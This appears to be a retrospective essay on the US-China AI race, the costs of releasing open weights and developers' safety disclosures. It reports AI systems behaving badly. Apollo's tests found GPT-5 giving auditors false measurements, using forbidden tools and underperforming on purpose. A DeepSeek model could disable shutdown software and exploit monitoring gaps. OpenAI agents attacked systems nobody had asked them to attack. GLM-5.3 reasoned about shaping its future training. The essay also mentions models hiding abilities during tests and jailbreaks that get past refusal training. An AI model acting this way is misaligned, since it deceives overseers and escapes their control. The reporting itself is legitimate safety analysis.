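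That week he most feared a repeat of the missile gap, the American alarm of the late 1950s over a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. A government convinced it was losing might rush to build superhuman AI and press companies to drop their precautions. He was just as worried about the opposite reaction, in which America would give up its advantage in chips or release its best models openly. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks, his AI adviser, took R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the 2023 order.

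Hendrycks had a simpler objection to plans like Amodei's. After R1's release, he remarked that any AI strategy that depends on a lasting American lead is fragile. Amodei's own numbers support this view, since a lead of seven to ten months is short, and he had to assume that AI would soon speed up its own development to argue that the lead would last. Mowshowitz thought haste would be most dangerous at that same point. The lead is more useful for safety work, because a few months of testing can matter even if the follower then catches up.

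### What LessWrong had predicted about China

Some safety writers had argued that America could safely slow down because China wasn't racing. In mid-2025 a self-described game theorist published *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* on LessWrong, with a list of quotations, and accused the forum of underestimating China and then refusing to admit it. Many readers disliked the tone, but the criticism of several of the people quoted was strong enough to deserve a response.

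Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, had said on a podcast about two years earlier that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". When a critic brought this up, he replied that only American companies were driving the race at the time and that others had since joined, as he had feared. He compared the critic to someone mocking a person for having said in 2006 that there was no recession. The comparison doesn't quite work, because a statement about risk is about what may happen later. Leahy's prediction failed, though he did say he had changed his mind.

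Garrison Lovely, a journalist, had a better defence. He had found no evidence in a 793-page report to Congress that China was racing to build AGI, and he had written that he was not asserting the opposite. DeepSeek's success doesn't refute that. When the critic asked what would change his mind, Lovely suggested dramatic state action, such as moving a large share of China's computing power into a nationalised project.

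Lovely was more critical of a comment he had once shared, by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer widely read on LessWrong. Gwern had described Chinese science as weak at daring leaps but excellent at following up once the goal was clear, and Lovely thought V3 and R1 were consistent with that. But Gwern had also said that China had no interest in an AI race, partly out of a "quiet confidence" that it could catch up later, which Gwern described as apathy. Lovely admitted that this second claim had held up less well. Gwern was relying on the physicist Steve Hsu, whose own account of his trip to Beijing suggests more energy. The people Hsu met were confident that China would get its AI training done.

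Another commenter sensibly distinguished two failures: people had wrongly thought Chinese AI was too far behind to matter, and they had been surprised that it came as open releases rather than as a secret state project. The critic's further claim, that a Western pause is useless because China would never join one, was only a theory.

Another quoted user had written that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing to build AGI. This was wrong about Chinese companies, since DeepSeek had publicly made AGI its goal, but whether it was true of the government was still unsettled. The expectation that Chinese companies would be fast followers was right, and so was the usual LessWrong estimate of a lag of six months to a year. The critic was also wrong to insist in the comments that China had "obviously caught up" and was even in the lead. In December 2026 the best open-weight models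 were Chinese and still some months behind the best closed ones.

### Forecasts against events

The lag has not clearly grown since Amodei wrote, although several people expected it to. In July 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, argued that the American lead should widen as the controls took effect. The gap in chips may well have widened. Testifying in favour of controls to a Senate committee in June, Feith (2026) said that China's best chips were falling further behind. As for models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, leads the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

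This counts against the view that chips decide everything, but it was not a clean test. The Trump administration allowed limited sales of Nvidia chips to China, and in February 2026 senators from both parties were preparing a bill to ban such sales, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported. American companies also keep stronger models unreleased, so a comparison of public models understates their lead. The access effect most likely explains the short lag, with help from published methods and distillation.

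Mowshowitz also thought the Communist Party would find open release incompatible with its wish to stay in control. DeepSeek's website censored forbidden topics, but people who ran R1 on their own machines could discuss them with it freely. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI expected China to have to choose between its AI industry and censorship within ten years, and Mowshowitz guessed it would happen in less than two.

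Nearly two years later, Beijing had not made that choice. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Mowshowitz was wrong about the timing and, so far, about the outcome. The government could still act later under the draft, because open-source exports would need a licence and officials could refuse one for a model they considered too dangerous to give away.

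Amodei's position changed more than Beijing's. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In January 2025 Amodei had treated self-improving AI as a way to make a lead permanent, but now he warned that it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a limit on how quickly a much stronger model may help build the next one. He still rejected a pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to reach more powerful AI first, and he still wanted the export controls, now alongside safety talks with China. He welcomed a hotline that the White House was setting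 up with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, a small version of the talks Mowshowitz had been urging since V3.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that America's lead was large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and backed the three bills that Amodei favoured for restraining China. He still thought Anthropic was racing to superintelligence and drawing others into the race.

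The two men now agreed on using the lead to allow more caution. However, Peter Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a slowdown agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. If Salib is right, the United States can bargain with chip controls only if it is willing to relax them in return for an agreement, which conflicts with Amodei's wish to hold them firm throughout.

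## June 2025 to December 2026: the costs of open weights and the demand for safety disclosure

In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. It added safeguards, which a company can do when it keeps the weights private. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expected other developers to reach the same level soon. In a LessWrong post that June he asked whether people who worry about AI should campaign against releasing such models openly.

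Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models able to help amateurs make bioweapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if companies kept such models behind good safeguards. He still thought the releases would probably do more good than harm, because they would reduce the larger danger of AI systems taking control from people. He described this as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He would not promote the releases, but he thought people mainly concerned about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them.

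### Greenblatt's estimate

Most of the deaths in the estimate come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt took to have killed about 30 million people. He thought open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. That gives

0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year,

less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt did say that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare and extremely bad events make up much of the average. He also thought that one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do. The total is possible on those assumptions, but his post doesn't show the steps.

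One reader thought 0.1 was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have simple ways to kill many people and hardly ever use them. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists lowers the risk a good deal, but did not think anyone could be confident that none would make a moderately competent attempt.

He also valued the deaths at $1 million to $10 million each, or $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubted that open release brings ordinary economic benefits on that scale. His case for tolerating the releases therefore depends on their reducing the larger risk from AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and expected AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity, through takeover or otherwise. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, which is 16,000 times his yearly figure for bioweapon deaths. A year of open release would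 save as many lives as it took if it removed 0.006 percent of the larger risk.

With numbers like these, whether open weights make a takeover more or less likely matters far more than whether the bioweapons figure is 30,000 or 300,000. Greenblatt wrote that open weights help by letting outside researchers retrain the models and study their internal activity, and by showing the public what AI can do. He wrote that they also hurt, because outsiders can use them to make AI more capable in general. He admitted that he had not fully justified his view of the balance. Mowshowitz, who feared above all that people would lose control of events, could accept every number in the post and still oppose the releases.

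After the incidents with OpenAI's agents in 2026, a LessWrong commenter took the point about public awareness further, arguing that criminals try out every open model, so the world learns early what it can do and has time to respond, whereas a closed model can become dangerous inside a company before anyone outside notices. The same commenter worried that open models might be too far behind to give useful warning. Someone replying to Greenblatt had earlier suggested that a dangerous model could hide its abilities during the developer's tests, then spread by itself after the developer released the weights.

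Greenblatt named several points at which he would probably consider open release harmful, including when models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half and when they can survive and copy themselves without human help. He also objected to releases that reveal important new methods the main rivals don't already have.

R1 mostly passes that last test, since OpenAI had found the core ideas first. DeepSeek's later work is harder to judge, because the company keeps inventing architectures and publishing them. Its September 2026 announcement of V4.1-Flash described a new design that uses 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters to read each token and 16 billion to write one (DeepSeek, 2026). Nobody outside the American companies knows whether they already had something similar. If Amodei was right that AI had been accelerating its own development since the summer, the best closed models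 may also have passed the limit on speeding up research. The best open models are only months behind. Greenblatt had guessed that companies and governments would probably not want to release models that capable, but the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still publishing weights that autumn.

### Whether safety researchers used the weights

One commenter questioned the research benefit in Greenblatt's calculation. As far as this person could tell, safety researchers had "barely used" the weights of R1 and V3, and had worked instead with an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and with QwQ-32B. If so, developers could keep most of the benefit to research by releasing only small models, which would become dangerous later than large ones. Someone replied that people did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger ones.

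Hardware is part of the explanation. R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which is more than the 640 gigabytes of chip memory in a server with eight H100s. Studying a model's internal activity takes more memory than running it.

Researchers studied the full R1 almost at once, though mainly by reading its output. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking multiple-choice questions, then repeating them with a misleading cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue changed the model's answer, a second model checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the cue's influence. For the professor cue, R1's chain of thought did so in 59 percent of such cases, compared with 7 percent for V3, the ordinary DeepSeek model.

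R1 did worse with other cues. When it followed a black square placed beside an answer, its reasoning mentioned the square's influence 25 percent of the time. When it changed its answer because the user had asked "Are you sure?", its reasoning almost never mentioned that influence. Chua and Evans concluded that reasoning models are more faithful than older ones on this test, but did not conclude that they are highly faithful.

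Chua and Evans used DeepSeek's account of its training to explain the difference. The company had rewarded R1 mainly for correct final answers, while developers of ordinary chat models often reward the whole response, including the reasoning. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o grade pairs of responses that gave the same answer, one admitting the cue and one hiding it. Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response that hid the cue in 63 to 71 percent of pairs, depending on which model had written them. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o was a substitute for graders that the companies keep private. It still shows that publishing a training recipe can help safety researchers, since outsiders can't connect a model's behaviour to its rewards if the company hides them. Few people in the January argument had mentioned this benefit.

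*Lie to Me* (2026) found that R1 acknowledged an influential hint 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent in an earlier study. However, the newer study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The researchers also used R1 through an online service and could not rule out that the model behind it had changed since the earlier study. They could have done so by running a fixed copy of the weights themselves.

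The full R1 also gave researchers many chains of thought to read. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) used them to examine how the model handles a text that contradicts what it learned in training, and found that very long inputs sometimes made its output incoherent.

Research on the models' internals mostly stayed small, as the commenter had said. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give false answers to questions they can answer correctly. Researchers usually have to train a model to lie before they can test a lie detector on it, and such a model may not resemble one that lies for other reasons. Chinese models are a natural test case because their developers already train them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The same model sometimes answers questions on these subjects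 correctly and sometimes asserts something false.

The group wrote 90 such questions and tried its methods on two Qwen models, with 32 and 8 billion parameters, which it chose because they fit on one GPU. Three methods worked best at getting true answers: showing the model examples of truthful answers, retraining it on honest answers about unrelated subjects, and having it continue plain text without the usual chat format. The strongest methods also worked on the full R1, although none removed every falsehood. Companies that serve closed models rarely let users bypass the chat format, so open weights helped here even when the researchers didn't examine the models' internals.

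The group had also considered using the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. This model produced far fewer falsehoods than R1, perhaps because Llama had never learned to censor, so the group dropped the idea. A small distilled model can therefore lack the behaviour a researcher wants to study in the large one, which weakens the case for releasing only small models.

By October 2026 safety researchers were also finding new behaviour in full-size Chinese models. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's latest model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might change later versions of itself, in tasks that never mentioned training. It might consider, for example, that misbehaving now could make misbehaviour more likely in future. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading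 transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it inferred its developers wanted. The same reasoning could lead a model with bad goals to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Højmark and Newman guessed that the behavior came from reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning. Checking this would require studying the model at different stages of training, but the released weights contain only the final model.

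These studies support a narrower version of Greenblatt's argument. Large open models have helped safety research, but much of the help came from readable chains of thought, the freedom to prompt the models as researchers liked, and a published training method. Researchers mostly used small models for retraining and for studying internals.

### From DeepSeek's methods to its safety plans

Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, asked in January 2025, "Does DeepSeek have any safety researchers?" Many replies were hostile, and some argued that open source was itself the safety plan. Another commentator reported having to explain to a former DeepSeek intern what an "AI doomer" was. Mowshowitz described DeepSeek's plan as "Yolo" and concluded that the company had no idea how to make the release of AGI end well.

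The R1 paper could not have answered McAleer, because it was transparent about the model's capabilities but disclosed almost nothing about its safety. A developer can disclose either without the other. In a full safety disclosure, DeepSeek would also have stated which test results would make it delay or cancel a release.

Mowshowitz also complained that DeepSeek had trained R1 to be helpful and harmless but not honest. Anthropic's researchers had long named all three as goals. Later work on censored models gives the complaint some support, since R1 stated falsehoods on forbidden subjects and retraining the smaller Qwen models for honesty reduced theirs. But the falsehoods came mainly from censorship training, and a general lack of honesty training may have mattered less.

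American companies tend to do the opposite, publishing safety findings but not model weights. OpenAI had Apollo Research test GPT-5 before release and included the results in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that the model sometimes gave auditors false measurements, broke promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing abilities, though it did these things less often than o3. OpenAI has also published excerpts from its models' usually hidden chains of thought. In them, models reason at such length about what a test is meant to reward that researchers found it hard to say whether a model believed it was being tested. Readers learn about real failures this way, but only the ones the company chooses to publish, and they can't examine the model themselves.

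### DeepSeek's record since R1

By the time McAleer asked the question, DeepSeek had already signed an industry alliance's safety commitments. It was one of 17 Chinese companies to do so in December 2024, and the commitments covered testing models for dangers and being more open about safety. A month later, DeepSeek published R1 with almost no information about safety or testing for dangers.

The version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 went further, with material on safety that DeepSeek added after comments from peer reviewers. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to GPT-4o's, and said extra filtering around the model improved it. The company acknowledged that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, and that R1's better reasoning made such instructions more practical. Eight months after the release, it also warned that anyone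 with the weights could weaken the protections by retraining the model, which had been one of Mowshowitz's arguments against releasing them.

In December 2025 Mowshowitz described the next major model, V3.2, as good for an open model but not at the frontier. This reaction was much calmer than the one to R1, partly because DeepSeek no longer stood out so much from its competitors.

The biggest change came with V4, when DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, to evaluate V4 Pro 0813, a version of its larger V4 model. According to the resulting *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the agreed fee did not depend on them. The assessment is a substantive response to the demand for safety disclosure, and it gave DeepSeek less influence over the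 result than an evaluation by its own staff would have.

In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a Chinese safety group's findings on DeepSeek's latest model. The group found that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring, and follow instructions to deceive during long tasks.

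Concordia AI published its assessment at a poor time, on 26 November, ten weeks after DeepSeek had planned to stop serving V4 Pro. DeepSeek had announced in September that it was phasing out the model and would send all requests for it to V4.1-Flash from 14 September. The assessment can still help people who run V4 on their own hardware, and it gives DeepSeek something to fix in the next version. But an evaluation can affect a decision to release a model only if it comes first, and that matters more for open weights because the developer cannot withdraw them after release.

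| What outsiders can learn | DeepSeek | Closed American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public; V4.1-Flash has an MIT licence | Withheld |
| Architecture and size | Published in technical reports | Mostly withheld |
| Training method | Largely published, with gaps on data and environments | Mostly withheld |
| Chain of thought | Visible in full | Usually hidden or summarised; OpenAI has published excerpts |
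| Tests by outside evaluators | Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro, published in November 2026 | Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5, carried out before release |
| Known safety failures | Described in the *Nature* paper eight months after R1's release | Described in system cards and research posts |

Open weights make up for part of what DeepSeek doesn't disclose. Anyone can test an open model without asking permission and publish results that its developer would dislike, as the researchers who studied censorship did. But outsiders can't learn from the weights what the company saw during training or what it would refuse to release, so they depend on the company to tell them, however open its methods are.

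### How other Chinese developers limited hacking

Two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors took more visible steps before releasing weights in 2026, both out of concern about hacking. In August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its own services but held back the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* expected their release about two weeks later. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai said it had protected the model by screening risky requests, monitoring its work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only on servers whose operator chooses to use them, so once the weights are public, an attacker has only the refusal training to overcome.

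Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually got past that training, and that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the American government's AI testing centre had also found GLM-5.3 highly capable at hacking. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that the model could also help defenders.

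Anthropic had announced a model with similar abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier and given it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Mowshowitz had argued in January 2025 that relying on defenders works only if they have a lead and use it. In this case the defenders used their lead, but it lasted only a few months.

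Moonshot tried to change what the model had learned. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. In a company test of exploiting real software flaws, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 |
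| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it kept about five sixths of its improvement over K3. Much of the skill of exploiting a flaw probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot was trying to increase. Greenblatt had similarly recommended that developers of open models leave out virology data. That might work better, since a model can be useful to most customers without knowing much about viruses.

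Removing data from a model's training set is harder to reverse than training the model to refuse. An attacker can easily undo a refusal, but to restore a skill the model never learned, they have to find the missing material and train the model on it. Nobody outside Moonshot can measure how much this helped, because the company released only the version trained without that data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, still found Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch. The company had disclosed a dangerous ability, how it measured that ability, and how far its remedy fell short.

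Constantin reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By the company's own figures it succeeded, since the untrimmed model would have beaten V4.1-Flash and the released one does not. But one careful developer can achieve little alone, because anyone who wants the stronger hacking model can download DeepSeek's.
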